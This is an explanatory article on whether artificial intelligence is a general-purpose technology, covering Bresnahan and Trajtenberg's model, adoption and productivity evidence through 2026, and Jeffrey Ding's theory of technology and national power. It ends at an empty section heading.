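# Artificial Intelligence as a General-Purpose Technology

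## What makes a technology general-purpose, and whether AI qualifies

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes its users' own innovation more profitable. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Economists distinguish them from other inventions because of their effect on growth. *Generative AI at the crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread, but growth returned to its old rate once the market was saturated. The dynamo's effect on growth lasted much longer because the dynamo kept improving and kept making new inventions possible in other industries.

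Since the late 2010s many economists have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) belongs in the same class. If they are right, the history of electricity and computing offers some guide to what AI will do to productivity and to the standing of countries, and that history mostly shows large effects that took decades to arrive. (The usual abbreviation, "GPT", is unrelated to the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".)

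### The three properties

The concept dates from *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg that became a journal article in 1995. They complained that growth models could not distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of "yet another electronic gadget". They proposed that in any period a handful of technologies sit at the top of a tree, with many industries below that build on them. The technologies at the top have three distinguishing properties.

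The first characteristic of a general-purpose technology is pervasiveness, meaning that it performs a generic function that many products and processes need. For the steam engine, and later the electric motor, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg took this function to be continuous rotary motion. Engineers found ways to sew, polish and cut with a turning shaft, although this use would not have been obvious from watching people do the work by hand. For electronics, the function is binary logic. A digital clock reduces speed with a chain of identical switching circuits, each of which halves it, while a mechanical clock uses gears that can have any size and any number of teeth. The same circuits are also used in computers and tape units.

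The second property is technological dynamism, meaning that the technology keeps getting cheaper or better at its function. A kilobit of computer memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than one cent about two decades later. Such price drops bring in users for whom the technology was not worth the cost before.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put most weight on the third, innovational complementarity, which means that an advance in the general-purpose technology raises the return to innovation by its users, and their innovation raises the return to advancing the technology. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing around 1900 and over 80% by 1930. They gave factories cheaper power and more freedom in arranging machines. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so the machines that needed most power had to stand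 near it. Once each machine had its own small motor, factory owners could put machines wherever the flow of work required. The owners, rather than the electrical industry, had to do this redesigning. Economists call such work co-invention. It covers the new products, processes and ways of organising work that users must devise before they benefit.

### Why markets supply too little of it

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg then built a model to examine whether ordinary markets would produce enough innovation of this sort. The model has one supplier of the general-purpose technology and many application sectors, which are industries that buy the technology as an input, can profit from their own research and development, and earn more as the technology improves. These industries need not have anything in common except the technology they buy. Transistors, for example, went into hearing aids, then radios,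 then television sets and computers.

Call the quality of the general-purpose technology *z*, its price *w*, and the technical level of one application sector *T*. For a microprocessor, *z* would cover its speed and number of transistors, and *T* the performance of the personal computers that contain it. The sector chooses *T* to maximise

π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*),

where π is its gross return and *C* the cost of the research needed to reach level *T*. Innovational complementarity is the condition that ∂²π/∂*z*∂*T* is positive: the better the chip, the more a computer maker gains from a further improvement in its own design. So when *z* rises, the sector raises *T*. The supplier earns a margin on every unit it sells, and better applications increase demand, so when *T* rises, the supplier finds it worthwhile to raise *z*.

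This feedback can reduce innovation as well as increase it. There are typically several equilibria (outcomes in which no party gains by changing its own choice), some with much innovation and some with little. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg compared the best equilibrium with what a planner would choose for society as a whole. The planner's outcome has a higher *z*, a higher *T* in every sector, and at least as many sectors using the technology. Their proof assumes that the supplier's share of the total benefit does not grow as quality rises, which they thought plausible but could not guarantee.

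When a supplier and users of a general-purpose technology trade at arm's length, with no agreement about research, no price gives both sides the right incentive to innovate. If the supplier sells at cost, users have the right incentive, but the supplier earns nothing from improving its product. If the supplier could charge each user the full value of the technology, it would have the right incentive, but users would get no reward for their own innovations. Any price in between gives both sides less than the social value of what they invent.

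The model has two externalities, which are effects on others that a decision-maker ignores. The vertical externality is between supplier and user, since each benefits from the other's innovation. The horizontal externality is between users. When one application sector innovates and buys more, the supplier improves the technology, which benefits every other sector too. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used this to explain why big early customers have mattered so much. The US Defense Department, the Bell telephone system and IBM all paid for electronic components that the industry could not yet make, and the results were useful to everyone else.

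Some invented numbers show how this works. Innovating costs each party 4. A sector generates a surplus of 10 if both it and the supplier innovate, 3 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. The sector keeps 60% of the surplus and the supplier gets 40%. With a single sector, the payoffs after costs are:

| | Supplier innovates | Supplier does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Sector innovates** | sector 2, supplier 0 | sector −2.2, supplier 1.2 |
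| **Sector does not** | sector 1.8, supplier −2.8 | sector 0, supplier 0 |

The supplier does better by not innovating, both when the sector innovates (1.2 against 0) and when it does not (0 against −2.8). The sector knows this, so it does not innovate either. Both end with nothing, although joint innovation would cost 8 and yield 10, a net gain of 2. Changing the split does not help, because each party's innovation adds 7 to the surplus when the other innovates. Each therefore needs at least four-sevenths of the surplus to recover its cost of 4, and the two shares would add up to more than the whole.

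With a second, identical sector, the supplier still pays 4 only once but collects from both. If all three innovate, the supplier nets 4 and each sector 2, for a total of 8. The supplier would get only 2.4 by dropping out, and a sector only 1.8, so none of them does. The horizontal externality is the first sector's gain from 0 to 2, which it owes to another industry with which it does no business.

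Having two sectors makes the good outcome possible but doesn't ensure it, because nobody innovating is still an equilibrium. A supplier that innovated alone would lose 1.6, and a sector that innovated alone would lose 2.2. A large customer could bring about the good outcome by guaranteeing the supplier a small profit. Once the supplier innovates, each sector prefers to innovate too, so the customer never has to pay out on the guarantee.

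### Disputes over the concept

The model is tidy, but scholars disagree about which technologies fit it. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) lists industrial control systems, recombinant DNA, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing among the technologies that scholars have called general-purpose. A long history by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, published in 2005, starts with the domestication of plants. Other scholars include only steam, electricity and perhaps information technology. Because the class has anywhere from three members to dozens, depending on the scholar, it cannot support firm predictions about the next one.

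Scholars disagree about whether a general-purpose technology must have many uses or only be widely used. Railways do one thing, transport, but nearly every industry relies on them. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2018) offers two definitions. One requires many uses, which excludes railways. The other, which Bekar and colleagues prefer, requires only wide use, and so includes railways, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Historians have also challenged one of the founding examples, the steam engine, because early versions produced back-and-forth rather than rotary motion, and Bekar and colleagues agree with this objection.

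The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. He points out that the cotton gin had large economic effects with only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has countless purposes and trivial effects. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen lacks one of their six defining characteristics because it has close substitutes. They add that economists make good use of other categories with blurred edges, such as capital-intensive industries. They deliberately leave large economic effects off their list. In their view, lasers qualify because shops, hospitals and observatories all depend on them, even though lasers fitted into the existing economy without disrupting it. If disruption were part of the definition, it would be impossible to ask whether general-purpose technologies cause it.

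The logic seems right, but it weakens the forecasts people base on the label. If lasers can be general-purpose without changing the growth figures, then AI could be general-purpose without causing a boom.

It is also hard to say when a technology becomes general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues write that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no obvious date when it became one. Some promising candidates, such as hydrogen fuel cells, never became efficient enough to qualify. Attempts to use data to decide which technologies qualify have gone badly even for electricity. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that later inventors cited electrical patents from the 1920s across a narrower range of fields than other patents from that decade. Bekar and colleagues object that someone patenting a radio or a computer has no reason to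 cite electricity, however much the device needs it. They also argue that missing evidence can never show that a technology is *not* general-purpose, only that nobody has yet shown that it is. A critic might fairly say that this makes claims about general-purpose technologies too hard to refute.

### How widely AI is used

*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, an OECD paper by Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), concludes that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code) has considerable potential to qualify as one. The evidence is stronger for some of the three properties than for others.

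The most systematic early test, *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022 working paper; journal version 2023), examined machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data. It searched 202 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and counted those that asked for skills in each of 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging. It measured breadth with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a technology's advertisements are spread evenly across industries and 1 when they are all in one industry. Machine learning's coefficient fell from 0.78 in 2010 to 0.65 in 2019, while the number of advertisements asking for machine learning skills rose from about 7,000 to 152,000. It ranked fifth for breadth among the 16 technologies compared, behind telecommunications (0.55), robotics, cloud computing and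 a style of software design, with quantum computing last at 0.95.

Such a ranking shows that machine learning had spread further than most fashionable technologies, but not that it had spread far. Vannuccini and Prytkova looked at absolute levels in the same years and drew the opposite conclusion. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4% of American job advertisements in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.5% or less in more than half the sectors. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3% of firms were using or testing any given AI technology. In Bekar and colleagues' terms, AI had many uses but was not yet widely used.

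Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, shifted attention from how firms were using AI to how they could use it. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a US government database of 1,016 occupations and 19,265 work tasks. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether each task was "exposed", meaning that a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it with no loss of quality. About 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed.

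The study by Eloundou and colleagues is best read as an early 2023 estimate of where language models might be used, not a measure of actual use. The researchers offered no timetable for adoption and warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee any change in productivity. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) later found that measures of this kind are highly sensitive to the assumptions behind them.

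Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), give a range of survey figures on AI use, including a Census Bureau estimate that roughly 17% of American firms used some kind of AI in March 2026. The surveys differ too much for an exact comparison with 2017, but the objection that hardly anyone uses AI is now much weaker. Use is still uneven, and is much higher in the information sector than in others.

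### Whether it keeps improving

Goldfarb and colleagues had no direct measure of improvement, so they counted advertisements for research jobs, reasoning that a technology nobody researches will not improve. In 2019, machine learning had nearly 20,000 of these advertisements, the most of any technology they compared. They made up 13% of all machine learning job advertisements, about the same share as in 2010. Goldfarb and colleagues conceded that researchers may use a tool without improving it, as most people who work with microscopes do. A high count is therefore necessary for dynamism but not sufficient.

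Baily and colleagues offer better evidence by looking at costs, since a model that scores higher only because its makers spent more on it does nothing for productivity. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Hardware improved as well. A $349 graphics processor delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second) in 2007, and a $299 one delivered 15.1 in 2024. AI has a stronger case on this property than on the other two.

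It is harder to say exactly what is improving. Algorithms, chips and data all have to advance, different firms control them, and different customers want different improvements. Makers of self-driving cars want accurate algorithms and chips that use little power, while drug companies want algorithms whose results can be explained, and medical data that privacy rules make hard to get. For this reason, Vannuccini and Prytkova proposed that AI is better seen as a large technical system, a term from the study of infrastructure for technologies whose parts depend on one another, such as telecommunications. They developed the idea in the journal version of their paper (2024), comparing AI with the internet.

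They also argued that AI has close substitutes, because most firms could go back to older software or human workers if AI disappeared. That was a fair description in 2021, but electricity would have failed the same test in its early years, when streets still had gas lighting and factories ran on steam.

The proposal to treat AI as a system corrects a simplification in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, which has one supplier choosing one *z*. AI has several suppliers, each able to hold the others back. But the proposal is closer to the older concept than it first appears. Bekar and colleagues already treat electricity as a changing bundle of dynamos, transformers and transmission lines, and their definition allows for a "closely related group of technologies". Treating AI as a system also leaves open whether it makes its users more inventive.

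### Whether users innovate with it

Early evidence on this point was suggestive. Goldfarb and colleagues measured how evenly advertisements for research jobs in each technology were spread across industries, treating research jobs outside the computer industry as a sign of innovation by users. Machine learning's Gini coefficient fell from 0.86 in 2010 to 0.60 in 2019, the most even spread of the technologies compared. The same test would have missed machine learning in 2010, which supports the complaint about hindsight. The method also only ranks technologies against each other, with no threshold at which one becomes general-purpose.

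Eloundou and colleagues saw a sign of complementarity in the gap between two of their estimates. They estimated that a language model alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks, and that adding software built on top of it would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. Most of the potential therefore depends on further invention. But much of that software did not yet exist, so the raters were judging what it might do. The gap measures how much co-invention AI needs, but it is of little use in predicting how much will happen.

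Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, described the early commercial uses of AI as narrow but extremely profitable, and argued that the technology would need "some new innovations" to become general-purpose across many sectors. He observed that AI had succeeded where firms did not first have to go through digital transformation, the rebuilding of their operations around software and data. An online retailer that adds a recommendation algorithm, for example, is already fully digital, but most of the economy is not. Every path he saw to wider use required that transformation.

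Baily and colleagues, writing two years later, find plenty of follow-on innovation. One example is ChatGPT, which let ordinary people use models that had previously required programming or a specialist website. Others are assistants inside office and programming software, kits that connect AI models to robots, and agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without instructions for each. Agents now handle medical appointments and insurance claims, and programmers give them whole jobs such as debugging. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI shows signs of being both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, a tool that makes research more productive.

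Their examples do not fully answer Bresnahan's point, because most come from AI developers and software companies, which are either suppliers of the technology or the digital firms he had already set aside. Evidence from other companies is more limited. In case studies of the information, healthcare, finance and electricity industries, Kane and Baily found companies in all four experimenting with generative AI to cut costs. Computer programmers adopted it quickly. In other kinds of work, regulation, skill shortages and high costs often hindered adoption, and some projects had disappointing results. Baily and colleagues accept Bresnahan's account of where adoption started and expect firms that were digital from their founding to lead again. They leave open whether other firms will reorganise enough for generative AI to become a true general-purpose technology.

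## Why productivity gains come late, and whether AI's have begun

The best-known explanation of why a general-purpose technology raises productivity late comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared the computer with the dynamo in a 1990 paper. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for productivity growth in American manufacturing until the 1920s. Slow adoption explains part of the delay, since motors still supplied very little of the power in factories around 1900. The rest was due to how factory owners used the motors. Many began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts and belts, so the factory ran much as before. The large gains came only after owners redesigned their plants around a separate motor for each machine. They had good reason to wait, because a factory laid out for steam still worked and would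 cost a lot to replace.

The slogan "AI is the new electricity", which the computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised, fits only part of this history. Electricity needed power stations, wiring and motors before anyone could use it. AI reaches people over networks and devices they already have, so one cause of the delay with electricity has mostly gone. But users still have to reorganise their work, and easy delivery doesn't help much with that.

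The internet is a good example because the same connection carried both easy and demanding uses. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb revisit data on 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Email and web browsing, which take little expertise, were slightly less common in large cities than elsewhere. Software for running a firm's operations was more common in large cities, where firms could more easily find people to install it and adapt the business to it.

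### Cheap prediction

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that each general-purpose technology makes something different cheap, and that this determines what users have to reorganise. Steam provided power and the internet provided communication. AI, in their account, provides prediction in the statistical sense, which means using available information to fill in what is missing. A bank that uses it to predict whether a card payment is fraudulent catches more fraud, but the rest of its work goes on as before, much like the factory with one large motor. Larger gains require a firm to change the whole system of decisions around the prediction, and the people who make those decisions may not agree.

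Their main example is a hospital emergency department. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained an AI on 246,265 emergency visits, and it predicted heart attacks substantially better than the doctors did. If doctors used it, the same tests would go to the patients who need them most. But better prediction also makes one of the tests less useful. Doctors who are unsure about a patient can order a stress test for about $4,000 before deciding on cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure that costs about $28,000 and gives a definitive diagnosis. When the AI's prediction has high confidence, the stress test mostly adds expense.

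Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. Doctors and administrators both prefer to start with a stress test when a patient has a 15% chance of a heart attack, and both prefer to go straight to catheterisation when the chance is 99%. At 50% they disagree. The doctor values the stress test at $125,450 and immediate catheterisation at $122,000, while the administrators value them at about $8,560 and $9,250. Administrators could withdraw the stress test, but doctors might resist and regulators might get involved. A hospital that expects this conflict may decide not to adopt an AI that would have helped its patients.

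Neither cheaper computing nor a more accurate model necessarily removes this cause of delay. In the example, improving the prediction from 15% to 50% creates the conflict. The explanation fits AI that informs decisions better than it fits agents that do the work themselves, but a firm that hands a task to an agent must still decide who checks the work and who answers for mistakes.

### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

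In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By the late 2010s economists had the same puzzle about AI, which was improving quickly while productivity growth was slow. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson considered four explanations in a 2019 book chapter. Three were that the hopes for AI were false, that the statistics missed the gains, and that a few firms captured the gains but wasted much of them fighting over who got them. They thought the fourth, that users need time to develop the complementary changes, explained most of the puzzle.

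Their later paper on the productivity J-curve added a measurement problem to the delay. Syverson explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. If a firm pays staff to put up an office building, national accounts count the building as output. If it pays the same staff to redesign the organisation around AI, the accounts count their wages as a cost and record no output, although the new organisation will be useful for years. It is intangible capital, a lasting asset without physical form. Write *Y* for counted output and *X* for counted inputs. Let *I* be the intangible capital a firm creates this year, and *S* the services it gets from intangible capital it created earlier. Then

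measured productivity = *Y* / *X*, and true productivity = (*Y* + *I*) / (*X* + *S*).

Suppose a firm with inputs of 100 normally produces 100. It diverts 10 of its inputs to redesigning work, so its counted output falls to 90 and its measured productivity to 0.90. Its true productivity is still 1.00, because the redesign is worth 10. After the redesign, the firm produces 112 from the same counted inputs, and measured productivity rises to 1.12. But the redesign is now uncounted capital that contributes another 5 of inputs, so true productivity is 112/105, or about 1.07. Measured productivity has risen 24% from its low point, while true productivity has risen 7%.

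People who cite the J-curve often miss that a boom in the statistics would exaggerate AI's benefits, just as an earlier slump would hide them. They also often miss that hidden investment can explain many years of slow measured *growth* only if firms divert more to it each year. If the firm diverts 10 again the next year, with no benefit yet from the first redesign, measured productivity stays at 0.90 and measured growth is zero, which is also the true rate.

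The effect was large for computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible capital tied to computer hardware and software would make American total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of this than hardware. They inferred the amount of intangible capital from how far firms' stock market values exceeded the value of their recorded assets. The estimate therefore depends on investors having priced those firms sensibly, which would be risky to assume about AI companies today.

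### What could refute it

Weak productivity data fit the J-curve, and so would strong data later. Syverson writes that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was broadly adopted, this would not show that AI has no effect, since the data can understate growth for well over a decade. He is right about the theory, but this means that national productivity figures alone can hardly count against it, so a fair test needs other evidence.

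One place to look is firms' investment in reorganising, because firms that are not reorganising are not building up hidden capital. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This looks more like light use than costly reorganisation, although hours spent using AI are a poor measure of money spent on reorganising.

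Researchers can also test the J-curve by following individual organisations. If it is right, those that redesign their work should first fall behind similar organisations and later overtake them. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by David Dranove and others of electronic medical records in American hospitals, which found that early losses did not always lead to later gains. Costs fell after several years in hospitals that could hire from a large local pool of health technology workers. Hospitals without such a pool still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, with little benefit.

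A third possibility is to compare industries. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI. By mid-2026 productivity seemed to be growing faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends had been fairly steady for years, and Soto and colleagues warn that these industries may have been on different paths regardless of AI. If the gap still had not widened some years after spending on reorganisation levelled off, the J-curve would be hard to defend as an account of AI.

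### The dispute over American data

Economists disagree about whether recent American figures show productivity gains from AI. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argued that the gains had begun (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace, which meant that each worker was producing more. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth at roughly 2.7% for the year, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade. He called this the passage from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", but said confirming it would take several more periods of sustained growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation.

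Syverson, writing in August, also finds faster growth but dates it earlier. Output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. AI investment was still very small then, and ChatGPT did not come out until that November. A burst of job changes and new businesses after the pandemic fits the timing better. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now, and finds this more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

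Syverson also checked whether productivity growth has sped up most in the industries that use AI most. On average it has, but with so few industries the pattern could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot despite little use of AI. Without retail the relationship is more than twice as strong, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is "thin statistical ice". *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) also finds that industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth. But a small group of industries produced most of the national improvement, and AI adoption explained little of it.

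Economists at the Federal Reserve reached much the same view in November. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably stems from causes that predate generative AI. The economists still expect AI to have large and lasting effects.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that productivity growth has picked up much. Output per hour rises in a boom partly because people work harder and machines run longer, which is not technical progress. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a San Francisco Fed series that removes this effect. By that measure, labour productivity grew only 0.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, when headline productivity was growing at an annual rate of 1.8%. The adjustment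 is sensible in principle, but nobody observes effort directly, so the adjusted figure is an estimate, and one year of it is not enough to establish whether growth has picked up.

Frey attributes weak growth to the need for people to check what AI produces. He calls this a verification tax, which is highest where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. In one large study, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, but in a trial with experienced programmers, AI tools made them about 19% slower. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so their result is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The need for checking remains a plausible reason for delay, and firms would have to develop new procedures to reduce it, which is another example of co-invention.

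Newer figures still do not support the stronger claim. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a high annualised rate, but quarterly rates are volatile. Productivity rose 2.1% over the full year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is almost exactly the pace Syverson found since 2022 and below Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025. Growth seems faster than in the 2010s, but AI probably did not start the improvement, and there is no clear sign yet that it has added much.

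### Two forecasts from one formula

Forecasts of the eventual gain vary even more. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 6.8%. They use the same formula, which multiplies four numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
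|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

The tenfold gap comes from three inputs that the formula multiplies together, so moderately optimistic values for all three produce a much higher estimate. Tripling Acemoglu's first input to 60% would raise his estimate to 2.0%, and also raising the second to 50% would bring it to 4.3%. The labour share contributes little to the gap. Aghion and Bunel's estimate comes to 0.68 percentage points a year, about the size of the pickup Syverson found. Acemoglu's is 0.07 points a year, too small to detect in data this noisy.

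In 2026, Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula to calculate total gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% in three scenarios running to 2030. They reached the top figure by assuming, among other things, that AI affects half of all tasks and that firms use it in 60% of the cases where it could help.

The formula counts cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, which is roughly what adding a tool to an old process achieves. It has no separate term for new products or for redesigning the system, and this matters for a general-purpose technology. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that the gains appear to come mainly through innovation and demand, and less through cost cutting. If so, the formula may miss much of AI's benefit. Measured gains in the survey lagged behind the gains executives perceived, however, so their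 impressions need some discounting.

### How fast AI is spreading

Long delays would be less likely if firms were already using AI heavily. Many more firms now use it to some extent. In the Census Bureau's survey, 3.7% of American firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. On the new question, the rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period ending on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

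Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that, averaged over six successive surveys, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 28% of those with fewer than 100. The trend may soon become harder to follow because, since 19 October, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.

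More workers than firms report using AI. The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found in late 2024 that 23% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 9% had used it every workday. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2% of workers used it for their jobs by May 2026. Yet it accounted for just 6.3% of all working hours and saved 2.2% of them. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" because fewer than half of workers use generative AI in most of the occupations and tasks where it is used. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborate. This again suggests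 that workers are using AI within existing processes.

Time savings give a rough idea of how much AI could be adding to productivity. The series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows them rising from 1.6% of working hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If workers had turned every saved hour into output, this increase would have added about half a percentage point to growth over the year. The true figure could be lower, because people may overestimate the time they save or use it to work less intensely. It could be higher if AI improves quality or does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Half a point would be a meaningful gain, but it would be hard to detect in one year's data.

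Bick and colleagues found that, in its early stages, generative AI spread at work as fast as the personal computer had, and faster than either the computer or the internet when use at home is included. Some people take this fast uptake as proof that the long delays of the past will not recur. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree, arguing that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes deployment from diffusion, arguing that how many people can use a capability matters less than how many do, for how long and for what. Their evidence includes the finding that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users used them on a given day.

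That figure was already out of date when Narayanan and Kapoor published it. They note that GPT-5 had dramatically increased the use of thinking models by choosing automatically when to apply one. This counts partly against their argument, because a supplier removed the obstacle with a single product update, without users having to learn anything. But a supplier cannot reorganise a hospital that way. Their distinction has also held up better than their figure, since in May 2026 nearly half of American workers used generative AI for work, but it was involved in only about one working hour in sixteen.

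## What the idea implies for national power and AI policy

If a general-purpose technology pays off only after its users reorganise, countries that reorganise faster should gain on their rivals. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, built a theory of national power on this idea in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that technological revolutions favour the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, even if someone else invented it. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reports that the book has drawn attention from Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak.

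### Two theories of how countries rise

Ding argued against leading-sector theory, which attributes a country's rise to a monopoly on innovation in a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. In a 2025 ECIPE interview, *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, he explained how his view differs from that theory.

A leading sector should benefit its country almost at once, while a general-purpose technology can take decades because every industry has to adapt it. In leading-sector theory, the advantage goes to the country with the pioneering firms, provided it can keep their discoveries from spreading abroad. In Ding's theory, adoption matters more than invention, so rivals can have the same invention and still benefit much less from it. Ding also expects growth to be spread across many industries rather than concentrated in one or two, as in leading-sector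 theory.

The two theories lead to different advice on education. A country that wants to monopolise innovation should train its most brilliant scientists as deeply as possible. Ding instead stresses "skill infrastructure", the institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers. A few brilliant scientists cannot adapt a technology to farming, banking and construction at the same time. Training many people in the same methods also standardises the knowledge, which makes it easier to apply in a new industry. In industrial Britain this training came from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age from degrees in computer science.

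### The historical evidence

Ding compared the theories in three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. Both theories can explain this, since Britain led in cotton spinning and in the use of iron machinery, so choosing between them depends on how the growth happened. Wellisz (2024) notes in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in British productivity. Ding credits Britain's many competent mechanics more than famous inventors such as James Watt. He also doubts that coal was decisive, because the Dutch had cheap coal by the time the use of iron machinery began to grow rapidly.

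The second case, from 1870 to 1913, separates the theories better. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, the most science-based industry of the time, and American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates. Yet the United States overtook Britain in productivity and Germany never did. Ding attributes this to Americans spreading machine tools (powered machines that cut and shape metal) and mechanical engineering more widely. He argues that this, together with interchangeable parts, caused the surge in American productivity in the late nineteenth century. Even in chemistry, Americans did best at the part that applied across industries. Universities such as MIT turned procedures like crystallisation into the discipline of chemical engineering, which oil refiners, food companies and dye makers could all use.

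Japan's challenge to the United States in the 1980s and 1990s did not end as leading-sector theory predicts. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and other new industries, but Japan never took over economic leadership. Ding attributes this to the faster and wider spread of computers through the American economy. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen consider the case strong support for his theory.

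Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan was simply too small. By his figures, Japan would have needed three times America's output per person to match its economy. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, which means it would have needed twice the output per person. Ding also rejects total output as a measure of power, because a large population uses up resources as well as producing them. He prefers Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies total output by output per person. Japan's total output peaked at about 71% of America's and its output per person at about 85%, giving it a score of roughly 60% of America's. China's total output is now about 65% of America's, but because it has four times the population, its score is only about 11%. Japan was therefore a serious challenger only if efficiency counts towards power. If size alone counts, China could overtake the United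 States without leading in the use of AI.

### How far the theory can be trusted

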